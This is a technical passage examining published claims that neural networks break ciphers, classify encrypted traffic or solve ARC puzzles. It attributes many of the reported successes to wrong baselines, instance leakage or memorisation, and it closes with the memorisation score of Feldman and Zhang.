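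A score can also exceed the baseline B by luck. Over N independent predictions, chance typically moves the score by the standard error, √(B(1 − B)/N). Chong and Salam (2021), in *Investigating Deep Learning Approaches on the Security Analysis of Cryptographic Algorithms*, tested neural networks on Speck32/64. Like most ciphers, Speck repeats a scrambling step called a round, and the full version has 22 rounds. The networks received a plaintext and its ciphertext and had to identify which of two, four or ten keys had produced the ciphertext, so guessing scores 50%, 25% or 10%.

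With three rounds and two keys, the best network scored 50.24% on 40,000 validation examples. The standard error is 0.25 percentage points, so this is no better than guessing. With two rounds and ten keys, the best score was 11.75%. Chong and Salam treat this as close to guessing, but it is more than eleven standard errors above the 10% expected from guessing. The network had probably learned something, though far too little to identify a key. With two rounds and two keys, the best score was 99.49%, but the same two keys occurred in training and validation, so this score doesn't show whether the network would work on other keys.

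### Output bits that depend on few input bits

Under a fixed key, each ciphertext bit is a function of the plaintext bits. For a block of b bits, a table with 2ᵇ entries describes that function completely. Bellini and colleagues treat a block cipher as a set of these functions. They conjecture that a fully connected network trained on only some of the possible inputs can't beat guessing on the rest. This is true by definition if the table entries are random. For a cipher, it depends on whether the output bits look random, and they don't when the cipher has only a few rounds.

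Early in the encryption, each output bit depends on only some of the input bits. Bellini and colleagues drew random functions of seven input bits whose output depended on only some of them. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on increasing numbers of the 128 possible inputs and recorded when it first got every validation input right.

| Input bits that matter | Combinations of those bits | Training inputs needed, average of ten functions |
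|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 35 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 32 | 88 |
| 6 | 64 | 113 |
| 7 | 128 | never succeeded |

Someone who knew which bits mattered would need to see each combination only once. The network needed more examples because it also had to learn which bits to ignore. The six-bit result is weaker evidence than the others because 113 training inputs leave at most 15 unseen ones.

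Irrelevant inputs make learning harder. In another experiment, the function depended on eight bits, the training set had 256 samples, and the researchers added up to 13 inputs that had no effect on the answer. When the added bits were always 0, the network eventually reached full accuracy. Random added bits hindered learning more, probably because they allow a network to distinguish the training samples by irrelevant details.

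The next experiment measured how many samples a network needs when three quarters of its inputs are irrelevant. The proportion is the same in two rounds of AES-128, the widely used encryption standard, where each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 input bits. With a single pass through the data, the network needed 24,883 samples to reach 95% accuracy with four relevant bits, 36,153 with six, 103,932 with eight and 952,149 with ten. The last two figures are roughly 2²ᵐ, where m is the number of relevant bits. From this, Bellini and colleagues estimate that imitating two rounds of AES-128 would take 2⁶⁴ samples, or 2⁶⁷ for full accuracy.

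Going from ten relevant bits to 32 is a long extrapolation. Extending the trend between eight and ten bits instead gives about 2⁵⁵ samples, and the same calculation on their results for repeated passes and 90% accuracy gives about 2⁷⁸. The exponent is therefore very uncertain, but even 2⁵⁵ plaintext-ciphertext pairs would fill more than a billion gigabytes.

A test of the estimate used a scaled-down AES with 48-bit blocks, in which each output bit depends on 12 input bits after two rounds. The formula gives 2²⁴ samples, about 16.8 million. A network trained on that many predicted one output bit with 99.6% accuracy.

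This is a real result, since guessing would score only about 50%. The samples cover only one in 2²⁴ of the possible blocks, so the network can't have looked up whole blocks. It must have learned most of the structure of a table with 4,096 entries and learned to ignore the other 36 inputs. But the table holds for only one key, and the network predicts only one of the 48 bits. If 48 such networks made independent errors, they would get the whole block right about 82% of the time. Under the same assumption, 95% accuracy on each bit of an AES-128 block would give a correct block about once in 700 tries.

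### One and two rounds of DES

In DES, an older encryption standard with 64-bit blocks and 16 rounds, each round changes only half of the block and moves the other half unchanged. After one round, a network can therefore get 75% of the bits right on average by copying 32 bits and guessing the other 32.

In *Neural Cryptanalysis*, Xiao, Hao and Yao used this 75% as the baseline for one round. They trained three networks on 2¹⁶ plaintext-ciphertext pairs under one key. Two of the networks, each with four hidden layers, stopped at 75%, so they had apparently learned only to copy. The third, with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, reached 99.7%, which means about 99.4% on the half that the round changed.

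Bellini and colleagues explain why this was possible. Each changed bit depends on at most seven plaintext bits. Six go into one of DES's small substitution tables, and the seventh is combined with the result. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so at most 32 × 128 = 4,096 well-chosen plaintexts should be enough for 32 output bits. Xiao's team had sixteen times as many, although theirs were random.

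The second round moves the half that the first round changed to the other side without altering it, so each of its bits still depends on only seven plaintext bits. Each bit in the other half depends on up to 6 × 7 + 1 = 43. By the same count, learning that half would take roughly 32 × 2⁴³ = 2⁴⁸ chosen plaintexts, which Bellini and colleagues consider infeasible. A network that learned the easier half perfectly and guessed the harder one would therefore score 75%.

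According to Bellini and colleagues, the published score for two rounds is about 60%. If the network was only guessing on the harder half of the bits, it got about 70% of the easier half right, so it hadn't fully learned even the bits with seven inputs.

*Neural Cryptanalysis* nevertheless counts two-round DES as successfully attacked, because no output bit is a plain copy any longer and guessing scores 50%. That baseline is right, and the network did learn something. But partial success on bits that depend on seven inputs is no reason to expect success on bits that depend on 43, let alone on all 16 rounds. The network stayed at 50% with three rounds.

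Xiao's team also trained networks on Hitag2, a car-key cipher that produces one bit at a time. The networks were about 66% accurate with 2¹⁶ training examples and 98% accurate with 2²⁰. The team concluded that Hitag2 is weaker than three-round DES. Bellini and colleagues are not certain how the experiment worked, but they think the networks predicted one output bit from a serial number under a fixed key, and that this bit depends on only 15 bits of the serial number.

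If so, 2¹⁶ random examples show each of the 32,768 combinations twice on average. Someone who knew the right 15 bits could make a table from those examples and score about 93%. With sixteen times as much data, the network reached 98%, which is no better than a fairly small table could do.

### A claim about full DES

In 2012, Mohammed Alani claimed to have trained networks that recovered plaintexts from full DES. Bellini and colleagues report that his attack needed 2¹¹ plaintext-ciphertext pairs on average and took 51 minutes on a single computer with a 1.9 gigahertz processor. For Triple-DES, which applies DES three times, he claimed 2¹² pairs and 72 minutes.

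DES has 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. A processor of that kind runs through only about 10¹³ clock cycles in 51 minutes, even with two cores, so it can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of the keys. Linear cryptanalysis, which exploits statistical patterns in DES instead of trying every key, needs 2⁴⁷ known plaintexts according to *Neural Cryptanalysis*. Alani's networks would have needed far less computation than trying every key and far less data than linear cryptanalysis, without any information about how DES works.

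Xiao's team could not reproduce the result, and they argue that the networks had too few parameters to approximate full DES. Bellini and colleagues also doubt that the result can be reproduced, and note that Alani supplied no source code. Neither team identifies what produced his scores.

Memorisation could explain a high score on 2,048 training pairs, whose plaintexts contain 131,072 bits if they are random. One of the networks had hidden layers of 128, 256, 256 and 128 neurons, which gives about 147,000 connections if it had 64 inputs and 64 outputs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 530,000 bits, roughly four times as many as the plaintexts contain. But Bellini and colleagues give an average of about 2²⁰ pairs for Alani's data sets, which is more than the network could have stored.

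### Keys made of text

*Deep Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (So, 2020) claims to have broken two modern ciphers, full-round Simon32/64 and Speck32/64. The networks receive a 32-bit plaintext and its ciphertext and have to output the 64-bit key. The claim applies only to keys made of eight characters from a set of 64 ASCII characters.

This restriction leaves 64⁸ = 2⁴⁸ keys instead of 2⁶⁴ and makes some key bits predictable. Chong and Salam, who adapted So's method, report that the first bit of the text key is always 0 and the second is 1 with probability 0.828. This is 53/64, which fits a set of 52 letters, ten digits and two symbols. All letters have a 1 in the second position and all digits have a 0, so one of the two symbols must have a 1 there. If we assume the symbols are the hyphen and the underscore, we can calculate what a constant guess scores on each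 bit of a character.

| Bit | Characters with a 1, out of 64 | Best constant guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 53 | 1 | 82.8% |
| 3 | 37 | 1 | 57.8% |
| 4 | 33 | 1 | 51.6% |
| 5 | 26 | 0 | 59.4% |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 53.1% |
| 7 | 31 | 0 | 51.6% |
| 8 | 33 | 1 | 51.6% |

The guesses form 01110001, the ASCII code for the letter q, so a network that always answered "qqqqqqqq" would get 63.5% of the key bits right on average. It would get the whole key right once in 2⁴⁸ tries. Other pairs of symbols that fit the 0.828 figure give averages between about 63% and 65%.

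When Chong and Salam applied the method to two other ciphers, Simeck and Katan, accuracy was about 63.6%. They conclude that the method seems to rely only on how often each key bit is 1, because different ciphers gave very similar results. The calculation above supports this conclusion, although it depends on an assumed character set.

To correct for this bias, So's evaluation subtracts each key bit's frequency from the network's accuracy on that bit and treats a positive difference as success. This works only if the subtracted frequency is that of the bit's more common value. The fifth bit, for example, is 1 in 40.6% of characters, so always guessing 0 scores 59.4%. Subtracting the frequency of 1 would make that constant guess look almost 19 percentage points better than chance.

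Even with the right frequency, a small positive difference can arise by chance. Chong and Salam used 100,000 validation examples for Simeck, which gives a standard error of up to 0.16 percentage points on each bit. A network that always gives the same answer would show small positive differences on about half of the 56 key bits that vary. A difference suggests that the network has used the ciphertext only if it is clearly larger than the standard error.

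To estimate how many plaintext-ciphertext pairs an attacker needs, So lets the network predict the key separately from each pair and takes a majority vote on each bit. If each vote is right with probability 0.828, eleven votes give the right answer about 99.5% of the time. But this assumes the votes are independent. If the network always outputs the same guess, all eleven votes are identical, and its accuracy stays at 82.8% however many pairs the attacker collects.

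So's paper presents the method as a tool for restricted keys, not as an attack on Simon and Speck with random keys. Restricted keys are a real weakness, because people do use text as keys and an attacker benefits from knowing which characters are likely. But the attacker has that advantage before seeing any ciphertext. Knowing the character set also lets the attacker search all 2⁴⁸ possible keys, which is a large computation but recovers the whole key. Two plaintext-ciphertext pairs would usually be enough to confirm it.

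### Random keys and very small ciphers

With random keys, each key bit is 1 half the time, so a constant guess scores 50%. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2023) used random keys on simplified ciphers in *Deep-Learning-Based Cryptanalysis of Lightweight Block Ciphers Revisited*. They also report that So's networks averaged 50% on Simon and Speck when the keys were random, as we would expect if the gains with text keys came from the character set.

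So's method did work with random keys on S-DES, a teaching version of DES with 8-bit blocks, 10-bit keys and two rounds. It predicted 69% of the key bits on average. Kim and colleagues reached 74% with a network that had about a fifteenth as many parameters. Its accuracy on individual bits ranged from 59% to 87%.

A score of 74% leaves less room for improvement than it seems to, because a single plaintext-ciphertext pair doesn't contain enough information to determine the key. S-DES has 2⁸ plaintexts and 2¹⁰ keys, which makes 262,144 combinations, but only 65,536 possible plaintext-ciphertext pairs. On average, at least four keys fit each pair that occurs, so no method can name the right key more than 25% of the time on new random examples.

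Chong and Salam trained networks to identify a cipher's key. Their best network identified the right key in 21.57% of validation examples, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This was close to the maximum that any general rule could achieve. The same network scored 46.8% on its training examples, well above that maximum, so it must have memorised which keys occurred with particular training pairs.

If S-DES behaved like a random cipher of the same size, even the best possible method would get only about 69% of the key bits right from one pair. Kim and colleagues' networks did better, which suggests that the S-DES keys that fit a given pair tend to share some bits, and that the networks learned to exploit this weakness of the toy cipher.

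On S-AES, a simplified AES with 16-bit blocks, a similar score means much less. When Kim and colleagues limited how many of the 16 key bits varied, average accuracy was 69% with nine unknown bits, 62% with ten, 52% with eleven and about 50% with twelve. Nine unknown bits allow only 512 keys, and one plaintext-ciphertext pair nearly always rules out all but the right one. Someone who tried all 512 would score close to 100%, so a network that scores 69% is missing most of the information in the data.

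For Speck with six unknown key bits, the accuracies were between 50% and 51%. An attacker could find the key by trying all 64 possibilities. Kim and colleagues conclude that using deep learning to recover the complete key of a modern cipher is practically impossible, at least with current methods and resources.

### Codebooks and copied keys

A table of letter pairs was enough to decrypt the novel because the same block always had the same ciphertext. This happens in electronic codebook (ECB) mode, which encrypts each block separately under the same key. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids it by mixing each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it.

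Bellini and colleagues describe a 2018 master's thesis in which Linus Lagerhjelm trained networks to classify encrypted pictures of handwritten digits. The networks succeeded with ECB and failed with CBC. Under ECB, blank blocks all have the same ciphertext, so traces of the digit's shape probably remain visible.

Encrypting a text word by word under one key has a similar effect. Suppose a network is trained to classify encrypted film reviews as positive or negative. If "terrible" always becomes the same string of bits, the network can learn to associate that string with negative reviews. A network trained from scratch starts with no information about what English words mean, so replacing each word with a fixed code hardly makes its task harder. The right baseline is therefore the score on unencrypted reviews, and a network that matches it has learned nothing about the cipher.

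Chaining doesn't hide repeated words if each word is encrypted separately with the same initial value, because equal words still have equal ciphertexts. Encrypting whole sentences removes many repetitions, since the same word no longer always starts at the beginning of a block. The classification score may then fall to 50%. This is a good reason not to encrypt text word by word, but it doesn't mean the cipher itself has become stronger.

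Made-up words can also repeat. A training set of 25,000 sentences, each with 30 random words, contains about 50,000 words of each length if the lengths are spread evenly from one to 15 letters. These include practically every possible word of one or two letters, about 94% of the three-letter words and about 10% of the four-letter ones. A codebook made from these sentences could decrypt about a fifth of the words in new sentences under the same key, so a network has to beat that score.

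A network can recover every key without using the ciphertext. If the experimenter encrypts each random plaintext with itself as the key and gives the network both the plaintext and the ciphertext, the network only has to copy the plaintext. This choice of key is unsafe when an attacker may know the message, but the network would still score 100% if the experimenter replaced every ciphertext with random bits.

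## Keeping training instances out of the test set

A network may beat the guessing baseline only because it has learned about instances that occur in both the training and the test data. This overlap, called instance leakage, can include repeated examples or marks that show which examples belong together. An instance-level split prevents most of it by putting all the examples from each instance in either the training set or the test set.

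### Deciding what has to be new

What must be new in a test set depends on what the network is claimed to do. A network that is supposed to break a cipher should be tested on keys that weren't used in training. The pneumonia classifier needed to be tested on scans from new hospitals, because a hospital that buys such a system usually won't have supplied any of the training scans.

After choosing the unit that must be new in the test set, the experimenter randomly assigns whole units to training or test, and each example goes with its unit. This split has to happen before any other processing. If the experimenter adds rotated copies of every picture before splitting the data, copies of the same picture can end up in both sets.

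Splitting by unit also changes how precise a test score is. Suppose a test set holds 50,000 packets of internet traffic from 100 connections, and the network is right half the time. If the packets were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/50,000), or 0.22 percentage points. But if the network gets all of a connection's packets right or all of them wrong, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 points.

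The next step is to search for leaks that the split has missed. Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing the two sets. Identifying marks are harder to find because they can be in any part of the input. Training a second model to predict which unit an input came from can help find them. A mark that belongs to a single unit does little harm if that unit is entirely in the test set, because no training example links the mark to an answer. Marks that several units share, such as a server's address, can still leak answers.

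Finally, if some test examples did occur in training, the experimenter should score them separately. Let s be the share of test examples that the network has already seen. The overall accuracy is then

A = s·A_seen + (1 − s)·A_unseen.

If one in twenty test examples also appears in the training set, a network that has memorised every training example and guesses between two options on the rest will score 52.5% on average. That looks like a small success, and a larger test set with the same proportion of training examples would make it look more certain.

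### The repeated ciphertexts in MIND-Crypt

The Speck experiment with limited randomness, where accuracy was 99% with duplicates and 50% without them, is part of a framework called MIND-Crypt. In *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers*, the researchers encrypt two fixed 32-bit messages that differ in one bit, always under the same key. They use CBC mode, where the first block has no previous ciphertext block and uses a random initialisation vector instead. A network has to identify which message a ciphertext came from.

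With only 16 random bits in the vector, the full training set of 800,000 samples contains 65,395 of the 65,536 possible ciphertexts for one message and 65,375 for the other. A lookup table made from this set would score about 99.9% on any test set drawn the same way.

The researchers trained a network on 5,000 samples per message and tested it on 70,023 distinct ciphertexts. It classified 53.58% of them correctly, which can't be luck because it is about nineteen standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. When they removed the ciphertexts that had occurred in training, accuracy fell to 49.90%, within one standard error of guessing.

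The network's accuracy on the ciphertexts it had seen can be calculated from these figures. The paper reports 5,307 seen ciphertexts, which leaves 64,716 unseen.

- Correct answers overall: 0.5358 × 70,023 ≈ 37,518
- Correct answers on unseen ciphertexts: 0.4990 × 64,716 ≈ 32,293
- Correct answers on seen ciphertexts: 37,518 − 32,293 = 5,225

That is 98.5% of 5,307. The paper's overlap counts for the two messages, 2,659 and 2,684, add up to 5,343, not 5,307, but using the larger total lowers the result by less than one percentage point. The network remembered nearly all the instances it had seen in training and had learned nothing that helped with new ones.

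The 49.90% score provides a little information about Speck, because this version of the task has a solution. If the random bits had covered the position where the two messages differ, both messages would have had exactly the same set of ciphertexts, and even a complete table would have been useless. The table-like scores near 99% imply that the random bits did not cover this position. Someone with the key could therefore decrypt any ciphertext, look at that one bit and always name the right message. The network didn't find a way to do this from 10,000 examples, but that is a small training set, so the result is only weak evidence of the cipher's strength.

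### A test that could only give 50%

The main MIND-Crypt experiment uses the full 32 bits of randomness, with ten million ciphertexts for training and one million for testing. The researchers trained four kinds of network on full and reduced-round versions of Speck32/64 and Simon32/64. All sixteen accuracies lie between 49.93% and 50.03%. The paper presents these results as strong evidence that the ciphers are secure against this kind of attack.

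They are no evidence about the ciphers at all. For a message of one block, CBC computes

C = E_K(P ⊕ V),

where P is the message, V is the initialisation vector and E_K is encryption under the key K. The researchers draw V uniformly at random and don't show it to the network. Whatever P is, P ⊕ V is then equally likely to be any of the 2³² possible blocks. Encryption under a fixed key only relabels the blocks, since it maps different blocks to different blocks. So the ciphertext is also equally likely to be any of the 2³² blocks, whichever message the researchers encrypted:

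Pr(C = c | P₁) = Pr(C = c | P₂) = 2⁻³².

No method can do better than 50% on this task in the long run, however much computing power it has. Knowing the key doesn't help, because decrypting C gives P ⊕ V, which is random if V is unknown. This argument doesn't use any property of Speck or Simon, so the networks would still score 50% if E_K returned its input unchanged. This also explains why removing rounds made no difference.

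Repeated ciphertexts can't raise the score here either. About 0.23% of the test ciphertexts should also occur among the ten million training samples, but each training copy is as likely to encrypt the other message as the same one.

The researchers left out the vector V so that the networks would have to rely on the ciphertext itself. In real use, the sender normally transmits V openly because the recipient needs it to decrypt the message, so an eavesdropper sees it too. If the network also received V, the task would have a solution, since someone with the key could compute P exactly, and the network's failure to find that solution would be informative.

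It is easy to check whether the experiment can detect weakness by running it on a cipher that is known to be broken. If the network still scores 50%, the experiment can't. This check complements the instance-level split, which stops a network from succeeding by memorising training instances but doesn't ensure that it could learn a real solution.

### Packets that identify their connection

The leak was larger and harder to see in encrypted internet traffic. Network operators want to know which application or website a packet belongs to, but they can't read its contents. Several research groups have trained neural networks to identify it and reported accuracies of up to 98%. Most trained an encoder, which turns a packet into a list of numbers, on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then added a small classifier on top.

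Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, trace much of this success to how the researchers split the data. A connection, or flow, is all the packets exchanged between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol. In all earlier work on classifying single packets, researchers had shuffled the packets before splitting them, so most connections had packets in both the training and test sets.

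With an 80% training share, a test packet from a connection of ten packets has no companion in the training set only about once in two million cases (0.2⁹). This would be harmless if packets from the same connection had nothing peculiar in common. But TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, numbers the bytes it sends:

1. When a connection opens, each side picks a random 32-bit starting number.
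2. Each packet carries a sequence number, which is the sender's starting number plus the bytes it has sent so far.
3. It also carries an acknowledgement number, which is the other side's starting number plus the bytes received from it.

A connection that transfers a million bytes in one direction uses only about one in 4,300 of the possible sequence numbers. All its packets have similar pairs of sequence and acknowledgement numbers, and with about 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, another connection is very unlikely to have pairs close to them. Many packets also carry a timestamp from the sender's clock, which changes little within a session. A network that has seen one packet of a connection labelled with a certain website can therefore give the same label to any packet with similar numbers.

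Zhao and colleagues tested five published models and one of their own, Pcap-Encoder, which they designed to read packet headers and ignore the encrypted contents. The hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a packet came from when the sites were visited over TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypted web connections. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Frozen" means that only the classifier on top was trained for the task, and "unfrozen" means that the encoder was trained too.

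| Model | Packets shuffled, unfrozen | New connections, unfrozen | Packets shuffled, frozen | New connections, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 85.7 | 71.0 |

On an easier task with 16 applications, the unfrozen models scored between 90% and 99% with shuffled packets and between 70% and 86% on new connections.

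Tests with frozen encoders show that little of the score came from the earlier training on unlabelled traffic. ET-BERT scores 97.4% when its encoder can change during training, but only 17.5% when the encoder is frozen, even with the leak in place. It still reached 97.1% when the researchers replaced its pre-trained parameters with random ones and trained the whole model on the labelled packets, so those packets alone were enough to produce the published accuracy. Freezing the encoder doesn't remove the need for a proper split, because every frozen model also scored higher with shuffled packets.

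We can't attribute the whole fall between the first two columns to leakage, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. For the test on new connections, the researchers cut every class in the training data to the size of the smallest, which made the training set smaller. In a related experiment on whole connections, ET-BERT did better when they used the original unbalanced data.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the packets shuffled and randomising the identifying numbers. When the researchers randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test set only, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. Part of that fall could have come from testing the network on random values in fields it had learned to rely on. When they randomised the same fields in training as well, accuracy was 52.2%, so at least 45 points of the original score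 depended on these three fields. The remaining gap between 52.2% and the 28.0% on new connections may come from other identifying marks, the difference in training data, or both.

Much simpler models use the same shortcut. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 98.9% with shuffled packets when it had every header field, and relied most on the IP addresses. Without the addresses it still reached 92.6%, relying most on the sequence and acknowledgement numbers.

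Splitting by connection still leaves the same addresses in both the training and test sets, because many connections to the same website share them. LightGBM, another simple model, did better on new connections than Pcap-Encoder, with a macro F1 score of 82.4. This score is an average over all classes that counts rare websites as much as common ones. Without addresses, it dropped to 40.6. Whether using addresses counts as leakage depends on what the model is claimed to do. An operator who wants to recognise known servers from the same network may well use their addresses, but someone who claims that the model recognises how a website behaves would have to test it on new addresses too.

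Some of the earlier papers attributed their results to patterns in the encrypted contents. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) surveyed classifiers for encrypted traffic and ran 348 experiments on hiding parts of the input. They point out that under TLS 1.3, a model should be able to learn only the length of a ciphertext from it. They also found that most of the proposed classifiers had used some unencrypted traffic, because they relied on old datasets. A model can use either the length or the unencrypted traffic to score well without finding any weakness in the encryption.

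### Tools that look for identifying fields

Sequence numbers are an obvious suspect to a network engineer, but other fields may not be. Two tools from 2026 try to find them with less expert knowledge. The first comes from the same group in Turin. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, compare a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on a second labelled dataset, collected under different conditions:

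1. Train the model and rank the input fields by how much it relies on them.
2. Take the five most important fields and retrain the model without each in turn.
3. Permanently remove the field whose absence gives the best accuracy on the second dataset.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that did best on the second dataset.

A field that improves performance on the training data but reduces it on the second dataset is probably a shortcut. The researchers then test the final model on a third dataset that the procedure hasn't used. The table gives macro F1 scores for random forests. The changed traffic is later than the training traffic, and the researchers also replaced its addresses and shifted its timestamps.

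| Task | Test from the training period | Changed traffic | Changed traffic, after removing fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six services over a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| 27 Android apps, one month later | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 Android apps, other versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The gains are large in relative terms, but all four final scores are far below those in the first column. Removing a shortcut only stops the model from using information that won't be valid later, and the lower score is a better estimate of what the model can do without that information.

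The tool also found a mark that nobody had reported. In the Android app data, the TCP checksums, which normally differ from packet to packet, were identical throughout a connection. The computers that recorded the traffic had left calculating the checksums to their network hardware, so the recorded values were not the final ones. Each checksum therefore worked as a connection number, and because the dataset's creators had recorded the apps one after another, ranges of these numbers corresponded to apps.

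The method depends heavily on the second dataset, because the tool keeps any shortcut that also works there. On the website task, the score on unaltered later traffic was 59.4, and removing fields did not improve it. The large drops in the table come mostly from the researchers' own changes to the addresses and timestamps, so the results partly depend on their assumptions about which fields are suspect. The tool also removes one field at a time, so it can miss fields that form a shortcut only in combination.

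The second tool, BiasSeeker, doesn't need a trained model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank the header fields in 19 public datasets by how much each one reveals about the label. They start from mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing the field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. The raw measure has a flaw, since a field that is different in every packet identifies each packet and so appears to determine its label perfectly. They therefore subtract the value expected by chance, E[I], and rescale:

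AMI = (I(X;Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]),

where H is the uncertainty in the field or the label on its own. An expert then has to decide which of the high-ranking fields have nothing to do with the task.

The paper argues that any field a model uses as a shortcut must have some mutual information with the label. This is true of a field that predicts the label alone, but not always of a field used in combination with others. If the label is the parity of two random bits, each bit has zero mutual information with the label, although the two together determine it.

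Wang and colleagues also tested hiding the suspect fields on six datasets, using a split by connection. Randomising the sequence and acknowledgement numbers had mixed effects. NetMamba's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 85.3% on traffic from one VPN service, but only from 98.9% to 98.8% on 18 of the 120 websites, and it rose slightly on another VPN dataset. We would expect small effects, because a number that identifies a training connection doesn't help to classify a new one. The 11-point fall on one dataset suggests that the numbers there also contained information about the application.

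Randomising the addresses and ports had a more consistent effect, lowering NetMamba's accuracy on all six datasets. The paper says that hiding server names, which some connections reveal in plain text, had the same effect, but in its own figures accuracy rose on several datasets. So no single list of fields to delete works for every dataset, and each needs its own check.

### A learned vector for every puzzle

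The unit is also disputed in a case where nobody hid anything. Each puzzle in the ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow the same rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to another input. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network, attracted wide attention in 2025 when its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, after training on about 1,000 puzzles.

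*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, examines where this score came from. HRM receives one input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, rather than all the puzzle's demonstrations together. A table inside the network turns the identifier into an embedding, a list of learned numbers. The network has to work out the output from the grid and the embedding alone, so it must store each puzzle's rule in its parameters during training, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier wasn't in its training data.

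HRM's developers trained it on the demonstrations of 960 puzzles, including the 400 they then tested it on. The training data did not include the answers to the test inputs. When ARC Prize repeated the training with only those 400 puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from training on the demonstrations of the test puzzles, with limited help from the other 560.

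This experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect, because the network could still apply what it learned from one of the 400 puzzles to another. A stricter version would train a separate network for each puzzle. ARC Prize didn't run that version, but expected it to score close to the 21% that an earlier method achieved with separate training for each puzzle.

By the definition used so far, training and test share instances, since each puzzle is in both. ARC Prize says that this is not data leakage, because the demonstrations are part of the question and every solver, human or machine, may study them. HRM is trained on them by gradient descent, a method known as test-time training. *How to Train Your HRM* calls such training necessary, because every ARC puzzle involves an entirely new transformation that earlier training could not supply.

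ARC Prize also ran the whole procedure on 100 puzzles that are not public, and HRM scored 32%, down from 41% on the public set. ARC Prize argues that the score could have fallen to 10% or less if the developers had fitted HRM to the public puzzles. With so few puzzles, the drop is less than two standard errors, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

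This result supports the method, including its training on each new puzzle's demonstrations. It doesn't show that an already trained HRM can solve a puzzle it has never seen, which is what many people would take a claim about reasoning to mean. The same distinction applies to the toy cipher, where a network learned the rule for one key. Training a new network for each key is a legitimate attack if the attacker has worked pairs for that key and enough time, but it doesn't produce a network that can read messages under any key.

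HRM's smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), depends just as strongly on its identifiers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version on 400 puzzles. It solved 40% with the correct identifiers and none with a blank or random one. They suggest that the identifier's embedding may act as a key that retrieves a stored program for the puzzle, though they didn't examine the network's internals to confirm this.

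Without the right identifier, the network has almost no information about which rule to apply, so the score of zero is not very surprising. A person who saw only the input grid would also fail nearly every time. The experiment confirms where the network stores the rule, but it doesn't measure how well the network would infer one from demonstrations.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also say that this isn't label leakage in the usual sense, because the evaluation puzzles' identifiers don't overlap with the training identifiers. That can only mean that the benchmark's two official sets contain different puzzles. If TRM had never trained with an evaluation puzzle's identifier, that identifier's embedding would still have its starting values and would presumably be as useless as a random one.

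Researchers broadly accept the method. In its 2025 paper awards, ARC Prize gave first place to TRM and third to CompressARC. The claim is easiest to judge for CompressARC, because it trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data. A fair description of HRM would include the training it needs for each new set of puzzles. On the 100 hidden puzzles, its training and answering together took over nine hours and cost $148.50.

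## Measuring how much of the fit is memorised during training

A clean split between training and test data shows whether a network works on new instances. If the network fails on them, the split doesn't show how much of its training score comes from memorised answers, or whether more training would help. Researchers can measure the memorised share by retraining the network without particular examples, or by adding extra training data that it can only memorise.

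### Leaving examples out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define a memorisation score for each training example. Training starts from random parameters, so repeated runs produce different networks. If S is the training set, h a trained network, xᵢ the i-th input and yᵢ its label, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i].

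Suppose a photograph labelled "bee" shows little more than a blurred flower. If 98 of 100 networks answer "bee" when the photograph is in their training set, and 8 of 100 do when it is left out, its memorisation score is the difference between the two rates, 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90. For a clear photograph of a bee, the two figures might be 99 and 96, which gives a score of 0.03. Networks can label the clear photograph from what they learned on other bees, but most have to memorise the blurred one.

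Measuring memorisation directly takes a very large number of training runs. Estimating it for one example with a standard error of σ takes about 1/σ² runs, so estimating it for n examples takes about n/σ². For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that is five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduce the computation needed by leaving out many examples at once. They train each network on a random 70% of the data, so each example is missing for about 30% of the networks, and they can use the same networks to score every example. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on a given example and 1,200 are not, which keeps the standard error of its score below 0.02. The scores measure memorisation when training on 70% of the data, not all of it.

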